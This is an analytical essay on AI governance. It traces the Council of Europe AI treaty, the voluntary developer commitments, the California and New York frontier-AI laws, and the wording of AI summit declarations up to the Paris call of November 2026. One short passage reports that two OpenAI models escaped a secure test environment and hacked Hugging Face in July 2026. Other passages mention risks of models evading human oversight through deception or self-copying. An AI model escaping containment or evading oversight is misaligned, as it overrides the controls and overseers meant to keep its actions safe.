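The treaty enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The first draft required six signatories, including four members. ICT4Peace expected the treaty to enter into force in early 2025, but it had not done so by November of that year. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that five signatories had ratified it, so it was probably still not in force. Entry into force comes on the first day of the month after a three-month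 waiting period, so a fifth ratification in mid-December 2026 would bring the treaty into force on 1 April 2027.

The most important ratification under way is the EU's. On 3 June 2025 the Commission proposed to member governments that the EU conclude the treaty. One article of the proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), approves the declarations that the EU would submit, which presumably cover its choice on private companies. American ratification is much less likely. Lamont doubted in 2024 that the Senate would approve a new human rights treaty, and an interviewee told Hoxtell that ratification was highly unlikely under Trump.

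### What the concessions bought

Campaign groups objected that governments had settled for whatever non-members would sign. AlgorithmWatch and others argued that most of the risk to human rights comes from systems that companies design and use, so a treaty that leaves companies to each government's discretion misses the main problem. An open letter that Lamont quotes warned of "little meaningful protection" for individuals. The objection has grown stronger since then, because the Europeans weakened the text for every party to keep the state that demanded the concession on companies, and that state will probably never ratify.

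The governments reply that a treaty open to the world needs wording that countries outside Europe can accept. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU members preferred wide participation to an ambitious text that few would sign, and their own citizens lost nothing because the AI Act already protected them. The committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, argued that the rules had to be binding but let signatories fit them into their own legal systems. The signatures give this some support, since all five states that wanted to limit the treaty to public bodies have signed it, including Canada and Japan, which signed after the first ceremony.

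The strength of the reply depends on ratifications that have yet to happen, and the Council of Europe's record is mixed. Its 2001 cybercrime convention has 76 parties, far more than the organisation has members. But China, India and Russia never joined a convention they had not helped to write, and governments eventually negotiated another cybercrime treaty at the United Nations. Those three countries did not take part in the AI talks either. The concessions could attract states like Uruguay, but the countries furthest from the European position would have stayed away whatever the text said.

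It is also unclear whether a stricter treaty was possible. If the committee had insisted on covering companies, probably only European states would have joined, and the AI Act already binds most of them. Such a treaty would have better protected people in places such as Georgia, Moldova and the United Kingdom, but only if their governments had signed, and the British government had sided with the United States in the dispute over covering companies.

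### How far the OECD wording held

The OECD principles set a minimum for some of the treaty's subjects but not all. The treaty uses the OECD's definition of an AI system and covers dignity, transparency, accountability, equality and privacy, with "shall" in place of the principles' "should". But its articles omit safety and robustness, sustainability moves to the preamble, and the treaty applies less broadly to companies and security agencies than the principles do.

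Even where the subjects match, the OECD text may not be the reason. The LexBlog summary lists it among the documents the drafters took into account, and business representatives in the committee asked for consistency with it. But most of these subjects also appear in European human rights law, which the mandate named as the starting point, so a common source is the simpler explanation. None of the public drafts shows a delegation trying and failing to remove privacy or equality.

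The OECD principles did not set an upper limit on the treaty either. The Commission, campaigners and, on national security, the United States all sought more than they got, but Hoxtell's interviewees attributed the limits they met to American law and the Commission's instructions. None of the accounts of the talks describes a delegation citing the OECD text as the most it could accept.

The treaty's wording may constrain later negotiators more than the principles constrained its drafters. Once the treaty is in force, an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so a single government could block any change to the duties. States that want further duties would have to write a separate protocol, which the preamble allows for, and persuade others to join it.

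## Voluntary codes for AI developers and the laws that followed

The Council of Europe's treaty lets each government decide how to deal with private companies, which build most of the world's advanced AI systems. By the time the treaty opened for signature, the largest developers had promised, in voluntary texts, to test their models, guard them against theft and publish information about the risks they pose. Laws in the EU, California and New York now cover the same subjects.

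### Eight promises at the White House

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, including protecting the weights of unreleased models and red-teaming, in which testers try to make new models misbehave. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model.

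Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so the companies promised little about the products they were already selling. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, and the White House called the promises a first step towards binding obligations.

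The words in the title of the White House's July 2023 text had already appeared in the OECD's 2019 principles. The phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" seems to date from the White House text, although the body of that text has "safe, secure, and transparent". When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) used "trustworthy" to describe the July promises too. Biden put the full phrase in the title of an executive order on 30 October, and the G7 published a code of conduct containing it the same day, as VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* reported. The UN General Assembly used it in the title of its first AI resolution the following March.

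### Eleven actions from Hiroshima

The White House had promised in July to work with allies on an international code. The G7 was already discussing generative AI under Japan's presidency in the Hiroshima Process, named after the city where its leaders had met in May. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* expands a companion set of principles into eleven actions. Eight of them correspond to the eight White House commitments.

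| Hiroshima action | White House commitment | Later binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test for risks and reduce them | Red-teaming | AI Act; California requires companies to disclose how they do it |
| 2. Look for flaws and misuse after release | Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | AI Act, through its duty to track serious incidents |
| 3. Publish capabilities and limits | Much the same | California, in a report on each new model |
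| 4. Share information and report incidents | Information sharing only | EU, California and New York, with deadlines |
| 5. Adopt and disclose risk policies | No separate commitment | California and New York |
| 6. Secure systems and model weights | Protect unreleased weights | EU and California |
| 7. Help users identify AI-made content | The same, for sound and images | AI Act, in a separate article |
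| 8. Research safety and social risks | Much the same | None |
| 9. Apply AI to the world's greatest challenges | Much the same | None |
| 10. Support technical standards | No separate commitment | California, as a subject company policies must cover |
| 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property | No separate commitment | EU law on copyright and data protection |

The G7 code copied whole phrases from the White House commitments. Both describe how AI could lower barriers to "weapons development", but the G7's drafters dropped a comma from the words that follow, leaving "design acquisition, or use". Both ask for an insider threat programme that matches the protection companies give their "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". Inflection AI, one of the companies that made the White House commitments in July, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*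 that the code built on them and extended them beyond the United States. The legal scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, likewise trace the code to policies that G7 members already had.

The G7 code also covers threats to democratic values and the danger of models that train other models, and it mentions incident reports, none of which are in the White House text. But the companies had said what they would do, whereas the G7 governments only "call on" organisations to act. They also qualified nearly everything, and the word "appropriate" appears in the text of every action except the ninth. In their own statement, the G7 (2023) leaders "welcome" the code, the verb the G20 leaders had used at Osaka for the principles. Like the White House, they presented it as interim guidance while governments develop "more enduring" rules.

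The G7 also promised tools for checking whether organisations followed the code. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, in which companies voluntarily answer a questionnaire and the OECD publishes their answers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms pledged to complete it. The OECD's first analysis, that September, covered twenty organisations. Testing before release was common, but many were at an early stage in developing methods for labelling AI-made content. No outsider verifies the answers, so they are better evidence of what firms consider normal practice than of what they do.

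### What the companies added at Seoul

In May 2024 sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The signatories included Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, so the wording reached beyond the G7. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) restates all eight White House commitments in their original order and calls them "current best practices". It keeps the promise on model weights word for word but drops some details, including the reference to watermarking. It describes its aim as "safe and trustworthy AI", without "secure".

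The new part went well beyond the White House list. Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below the thresholds. It would choose these thresholds itself, though with input from its home government "as appropriate".

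Four developers had already agreed in 2023 to let governments test their models before release, but Politico found in April 2024 that three had yet to provide access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The magazine asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### How the promises reached legislation

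Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for general-purpose models, to encourage codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". The Hiroshima code was an obvious candidate, since France, Germany, Italy and the Commission had helped to write it. In brief terms, Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

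The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted it, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission treats the code as a way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, and those that do not sign have to show this by other means. Meta, which had accepted both the White House and the Seoul commitments, refused to sign because it thought the code went further than the Act.

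California legislators started from what companies were already doing when they wrote the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. One of its opening findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is that the major developers have "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". The legislature added that some developers' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory.

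The AI company Anthropic supported the bill on similar grounds. In a letter quoted in *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis of the bill, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and warned that without a law, competition could lead companies to cut back their safety programmes. A company that already publishes a safety framework has little more to do to comply with a duty to publish one, and it gains if the law puts the same duty on its rivals.

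### Four duties compared

| Duty | Voluntary texts, 2023–24 | EU code, 2025 | California, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | Test new models and, under the Seoul text, withhold any whose risks stay too high | Report to the AI Office before the model goes on the market | Publish summaries of the company's own assessments by the release date |
| Incident reporting | In the Hiroshima code only, without a deadline | Two days for the worst damage to infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach | Fifteen days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
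| Security of weights | Protect "unreleased" weights from outsiders and insiders | Protect "unreleased model parameters", including from insiders | Publish and follow practices for securing "unreleased model weights" |
| Published safety policies | Publish a framework | Give the framework to the AI Office and publish a summary where necessary | Publish the framework, follow it and review it every year |

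The wording on model weights changed least. The White House, Hiroshima and Seoul texts and SB 53 all use the word "unreleased", and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) uses it to describe the EU code. Under this wording, a company that lets anyone download its weights has no duty to guard them, so the texts avoid the dispute over whether companies should release powerful models in this way.

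California law gives developers a stronger duty to publish their policies than the Seoul text did. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million and a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking its own rules. The EU code is weaker than the Seoul text on publication, because the regulator receives the framework but the public may see only a summary.

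The EU's rules on risk assessment went further than the voluntary texts, while California's SB 53 fell short of them in two respects. The White House commitments covered bias and discrimination as well as weapons and cyberattacks. SB 53 covers only "catastrophic" risks, which it defines as contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also leaves out the Seoul promise not to release a model that is too dangerous, and the committee's analysis confirms that it prescribes no particular standards. The promise can still bind a company that includes it in its published framework, but the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

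Incident reporting hardly existed in the voluntary texts, so legislators had little wording to copy. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* traces the EU reporting deadlines to the AI Act. If hackers copied the weights of an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, the EU code would probably require the company to tell the AI Office within five days. SB 53 would not require it to tell anyone, because unauthorised access to weights counts as an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The July 2025 draft of the bill had no such condition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

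New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets a 72-hour deadline. In other respects it now resembles California's law, although the bill that New York's legislature first passed did not.

### Whether the codes held back stricter laws

The historical argument that modest first steps weaken demand for stronger ones also applies to voluntary AI codes. If companies can point to promises they have already made, legislators have to explain why a law is necessary. OpenAI made almost this argument in August 2025, while California was debating SB 53. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, asked the state to treat developers as compliant "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU code, or when they enter a safety agreement with a federal agency. Signing a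 voluntary text would have replaced the duties in state law.

The legislature accepted only a small part of the idea. SB 53 lets the state's emergency services office recognise a federal incident-reporting standard, but only if it is equivalent to California's or stricter. A company that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it breaks California law. The clause does not cover the EU code. The committee's account of the July version does not list the clause, so legislators apparently added it after OpenAI sent its letter, although the letter may not have been the reason.

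The bill did become weaker over the summer. The committee listed the changes that legislators had made "to address opposition concerns":

- They removed the annual independent audits that would have begun in 2030.
- They lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They replaced public reports on the risks of models in internal use with confidential summaries.
- They took away the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer.

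These changes brought the bill closer to what companies were doing voluntarily. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill, complaining about trade secrets, penalties, a special whistleblower rule for a single industry, and the exemption for smaller developers. Their published objections were not based on the voluntary codes.

A stricter bill, SB 1047, had failed the year before for reasons that had even less to do with the codes. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed it three months after the Seoul summit, so the companies' promises had not satisfied lawmakers. Newsom vetoed it. In the passages of his veto message that the committee quotes, he objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. He did not argue there that voluntary promises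 were enough, and he wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted".

There is better evidence that the codes prepared the way for law. When the White House announced AI companies' commitments, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the step "must lead towards future binding regulations". California's law supports this view because it made a voluntary practice mandatory and cited that practice as the reason.

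In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August it wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, along with stronger security, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. SB 53 counts loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so the law might not have required OpenAI to report the escape.

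Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. The year before, OpenAI had warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but young firms often could not.

### New York and the federal government

California's AI law constrained New York's RAISE Act more clearly than any voluntary code did. The version passed in 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that legislators won back some provisions before she signed the bill that December, on the understanding that they would amend it in 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum fines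 to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold.

Critics charged that Hochul had acted for AI developers. She could also rely on a comparison with a law that California had just passed and that the industry was preparing to follow. New York's law still differed from California's in some ways. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, mentions a new office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, a power that California's legislature had removed from its own bill.

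SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The final RAISE Act was signed in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

The main threat to the two state laws comes from the federal government. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a December 2025 White House order that sought to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one (pre-emption). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June 2026 that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of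 AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The proposal would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

A Senate draft from September would go further in both regulating AI companies and overriding state laws. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would impose a duty of care on the companies and let the federal government stop unsafe releases. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democratic gains in the November elections to leave the mixture of state laws in place for now but possibly lead to a federal standard.

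### A floor for some duties

The laws required at least as much as the voluntary codes on securing model weights, and the two American state laws did the same on publishing safety policies. California's law required less on risk assessment, leaving out the social risks and the promise to withhold dangerous models. The voluntary commitments on incident reporting were so limited that any legal deadline went further.

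How much the texts influenced the laws is less certain, because both drew on company practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety framework before the Seoul summit, and California's legislators could have copied those frameworks even if no government had collected them into a declaration. The summit more likely contributed by extending the practice to companies that had no framework, which made it easier for legislators to call it an industry standard.

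The evidence does not show that the codes set a ceiling on what later laws could require. Some legislators failed to get the audits and the ban on dangerous releases they wanted, but apart from OpenAI's letter, the objections on record concern costs, confidentiality and scope. The federal proposals would set a ceiling by law, because their pre-emption clauses would forbid a state to go further even where its legislature had the votes. The saving clause in the Council of Europe's treaty, by contrast, lets parties go further.

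## The summit declarations from Bletchley to Paris

Governments issued a declaration at each of the four AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. At the Seoul summit, companies also promised to publish safety frameworks. In November 2026 France gathered a smaller group of governments and companies in Paris and issued another declaration, outside the summit series.

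None of these summits has a charter, a fixed membership or a vote. The host invites guests, writes a draft and asks them to endorse it. A government that dislikes the result can decline.

| Text | Who supported it | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China, India, Brazil |
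| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil, Ireland |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, later 91 | None of the leading AI powers |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 countries and 9 companies | United States, China, Germany, India, Google, Meta |

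### The risk wording of 2023 and 2024

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) focuses on frontier AI. Its supporters, including the United States and China, accepted that such models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might pursue something its makers did not want. They wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through safety tests.

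The governments themselves promised much less. They "affirm", "recognise" and "encourage", and their strongest verb, "resolve", applies to cooperation and research. The word "commit" does not appear in the declaration.

A smaller group, which did not include China, met on the summit's second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and ten AI developers recognised the importance of bringing governments and companies together. The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration six months later, so this core group had already formed at Bletchley.

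The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the leaders' declaration, a statement on safety science and a longer statement that ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the next day. The leaders, who all represented democracies or close partners of the United States, promised to protect "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". The ministers, who included those of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, kept the reference to human rights but left out the one to democratic values.

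The ministers replaced "catastrophic" with "severe", but they described the risks more exactly than the Bletchley drafters had. One severe risk was a model that could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in getting chemical or biological weapons. Another was a model able or prone to "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations", which moved some of the responsibility for testing from companies to governments.

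They also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. This was the closest the summits came to a mandate, although nobody was responsible for checking whether the work was done.

In their statement, the ministers are "committed" to four things, all concerning innovation or education, such as access to AI resources for small firms. In the part on safety, the verbs are recognise, acknowledge, encourage and plan.

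China, Brazil and Ireland supported the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the ministers' list. The published documents contain no explanation. Absence does not necessarily mean disagreement, since Ireland belongs to the EU, which did sign.

### The Paris statement and two refusals

France and India co-chaired the 2025 summit, and its statement is about making AI "inclusive and sustainable". The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 signatory countries, including China, Brazil and Ireland. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 22 signed the 2025 statement. The six that did not were the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

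The Paris statement breaks with the wording of the earlier texts. The word "risk", in any form, occurs 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration and 22 times in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but only once in the Paris statement, which is somewhat shorter. There it refers to "information integrity", that is, to false or misleading content. The Paris statement does not mention frontier models, catastrophic harm, loss of control or testing. The closest it comes to testing is "audit", in a list of things that a new public-interest platform would support.

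The signatories of the Paris statement "commend" the role of Bletchley and Seoul in advancing cooperation on safety and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there. They repeated nothing that governments had agreed at either summit, although France had supported both earlier texts. The statement also does not mention the deadline for thresholds, which had arrived.

The omission was deliberate, or at least consistent with the organisers' views. Transformer's *Leaked*, which published a draft of the statement before the summit, reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI told the magazine that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk".

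The draft is dated 30 January and matches the final text except for the number of participating countries and small editorial changes. EU governments were already approving the statement by correspondence in the first week of February. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note to member states' ambassadors, presented the summit as the successor to Bletchley and Seoul. All delegations had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Any bargaining must have happened in January or earlier, and the criticism that followed the leak did not change the substance of the text.

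The United States and the United Kingdom seem to have refused to sign for opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his summit speech, and Transformer had predicted that the draft's emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability would put off the new Trump administration. The US government was also unlikely to welcome the signatories' warning against "market concentration", reported in The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), because most of the largest AI companies are based in the United States. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

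A redraft that satisfied one of them might therefore have put off the other. The British objection came closer to defending the Bletchley wording, but it concerned national security in general, and the government did not publicly make restoring the 2023 language a condition for signing. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had offered a different reason in Transformer, where he said Britain should "strongly consider" staying out if the Americans did.

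Krishnamurthy (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, reported that the discussions had sidelined AI risks and that many experts worried about deepening divisions between countries.

### Everyone signs in New Delhi

A year later both governments signed the New Delhi Declaration. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Russia among the endorsers, and Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, adds the EU. Russia had not supported any of the earlier texts. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined afterwards. Bletchley and New Delhi are the only summits where the United States and China signed the same declaration.

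India built its text around seven "chakras", or pillars. They cover wider access to the resources AI needs, growth that benefits society, security and trust, scientific research, social empowerment, people's skills, and the resilience and efficiency of AI systems. Only the pillar on security and trust is mainly about danger, and its heading uses "secure" and "trusted" but not "safe". No pillar is devoted to catastrophic harm or loss of control.

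CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the declaration's contents as voluntary principles. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi found that the declaration assigns no responsibilities and creates no duties to monitor or report. A government or company could therefore endorse it without agreeing to test anything.

The Indian hosts did not start from the Paris statement, although India had co-chaired the Paris summit. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft sent to EU delegations beforehand, opens with a Sanskrit motto about the welfare of all, then leaves a blank for the number of participating countries. The final text in NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) keeps the motto but omits the number.

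India also wanted the summit to attract investment. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the event a "grand success" and said it had drawn more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment pledges, NewsX reported. A host seeking investment gains more from wide attendance than from a sentence about catastrophe that some guests would resist.

### The return of risk wording in November 2026

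On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty people in Paris and by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Macron wrote that AI's rapid advance involved real risks to collective security. The Élysée, the French president's office, calls the declaration that followed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Government of the Netherlands calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

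Accounts of who signed also differ. The Dutch government lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and includes a tenth company, the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The Dutch list is the better guide because it comes from a signatory.

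Only five of the nine countries had been at Bletchley. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc does not report their reasons. Black Forest Labs of Germany, Domyn of Italy, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI of the United States signed although their governments did not.

The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a focus on misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework should also cover risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". This wording brings back the subject of control and is more direct than the Bletchley phrase "issues of control". The word "catastrophic" did not return, and the nearest equivalents are "large-scale damages" and "serious harm".

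| Text | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control | Testing | Main verbs on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "Catastrophic" | "Issues of control" | Developers' responsibility | "Affirm", "resolve" |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | "Severe" risks | Evading oversight | Governments promote outside evaluation | "Recognize", "plan" |
| Paris, February 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | "Commend", "note" |
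| New Delhi, 2026 | No pillar | No pillar | No one has a duty | Voluntary principles |
| Paris, November 2026 | "Large-scale damages" | Named | Developers support outside evaluation | "Commit", "recognize" |

The verbs changed too. Developers "commit" to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, "including during training and internal use". Governments commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. Both agree to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, leaving out sensitive details.

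Several of these promises are narrower than they appear. The shutdown mechanisms apply to operations within a developer's control, so a company that has released its model's weights has no duty to stop the copies that other people run. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", and a company that has never admitted outside testers could cite that as its existing practice. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which adds nothing in a country without such standards. The older verb "recognize" covers the most contentious subjects, including legal responsibility for large-scale damage and a shared way of classifying incidents.

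The Bletchley, Seoul and February 2025 texts all mention human rights, but the November 2026 declaration does not. Its purpose is to protect "citizens, businesses and institutions".

The signatories credit earlier work with laying the groundwork. They name the G7's Hiroshima process, the companies' Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting on AI at Evian, a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They do not mention Bletchley, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, New Delhi or France's own statement of February 2025.

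In February 2025, governments praised Bletchley but dropped its wording on risk. In November 2026, a smaller group took up the same risks without mentioning Bletchley. Counting citations of Bletchley would therefore give the wrong answer about continuity in both cases.

### Why hosts could drop the wording

Macron hosted in both February 2025 and November 2026, yet the two Paris texts hardly resemble each other. The AI incidents of 2026 and the Security Council's discussion are the most likely reasons for the change. Earlier agreed language does not explain it well, because France had accepted the same language before both meetings.

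Unlike sponsors in the UN General Assembly, summit hosts do not have to mark their changes to an earlier text. French officials could leave out "catastrophic" without showing the deletion to the governments that had agreed to the word. A delegation that wanted it back in January 2025 would have had to propose it as an addition, which is a weaker position than defending existing wording.

The choice of co-chair may also matter. South Korea co-chaired the Seoul summit with the United Kingdom, which had written the Bletchley text, and the Seoul documents open by building on that work. France co-chaired the Paris summit with India, the next host, so no previous host helped run it. Two summits are too few to prove the point, and the Paris organisers' scepticism about catastrophic risk could explain the difference.

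Unlike the OECD principles, the summit texts have no permanent secretariat. After Seoul, no official was responsible for asking ministers for their thresholds. But the lack of a secretariat cannot be the whole explanation, because G20 leaders kept reaffirming their principles until 2024 without one.

Unlike the AI summits, the G20 has a fixed membership that must agree on one declaration. In a consensus body, as in the earlier example of three states, the old text stays in place for everyone if the members cannot agree on a new one. A summit declaration also stays on record, and neither the UK nor the US has withdrawn from the Bletchley Declaration. But the host of the next summit can write a different text for whoever is willing to sign.

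States lose little by refusing to sign. The United States was willing to join declarations on AI but preferred to choose their subject. It declined in February 2025, signed in New Delhi and stayed out again in November 2026. A week later, Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that the United States had signed a declaration with nine partners on preventing the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Britain and Japan signed both declarations.

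The stronger text was also possible because states could stay out. If the November 2026 declaration had needed the consent of all 91 endorsers of the New Delhi declaration, any of them could have removed the sentence on loss of control.

### Whether repeated declarations do harm

Floridi sees the whole series of declarations as a problem of what he calls normative inflation. When a central bank issues more currency but the economy produces no more goods, each note buys less. Similarly, he argues, if governments issue more declarations without more enforcement, each one influences behaviour less.

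His concern is with non-binding texts that take the place of law, which he calls substitutive. He contrasts them with "iterative" texts, such as the early data protection guidelines that led to European legislation. A drafter can tell which kind a text is likely to be by looking for four features:

- an expiry date or a review
- a timeline towards a binding agreement
- responsibilities for identifiable actors
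- duties to monitor or report

Floridi finds the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts largely substitutive. He makes a partial exception for the OECD principles because OECD members already review one another's policies.

He expects the damage to come in three ways. People stop paying attention when every summit is called decisive. They lose confidence in institutions whose announcements have no consequences. Companies and governments go on behaving as before, since taking part demands nothing of them and refusing looks bad. The public sees the activity and concludes that somebody is in charge. Campaigners know better, but they use up their time on drafting panels, and officials can answer their demands for law by saying that governance is under way.

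The texts support part of this. Three years of summits have not produced a binding international agreement. The Council of Europe's treaty does not count, because its negotiators received their mandate before Bletchley. The Seoul deadline is even stronger evidence. It was a dated promise by identifiable ministers, though Floridi gives the Ministerial Statement no credit for it, and it lapsed without any of them having to explain why. The November 2026 signatories did not revive it, and Stanciuc notes that their text sets no shared limits on risk.

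Floridi's account of repetition fits less well. He opens his paper by writing that Bletchley, Seoul and Paris each "pledged historic cooperation on AI safety". The Paris statement of February 2025 made no such pledge. Its only use of "urgency" concerns inequality between countries and help for developing ones. Governments stopped giving the warning about frontier AI for at least a year because the hosts had other priorities, rather than repeating it until people stopped listening. Some of them then gave it again with stronger verbs.

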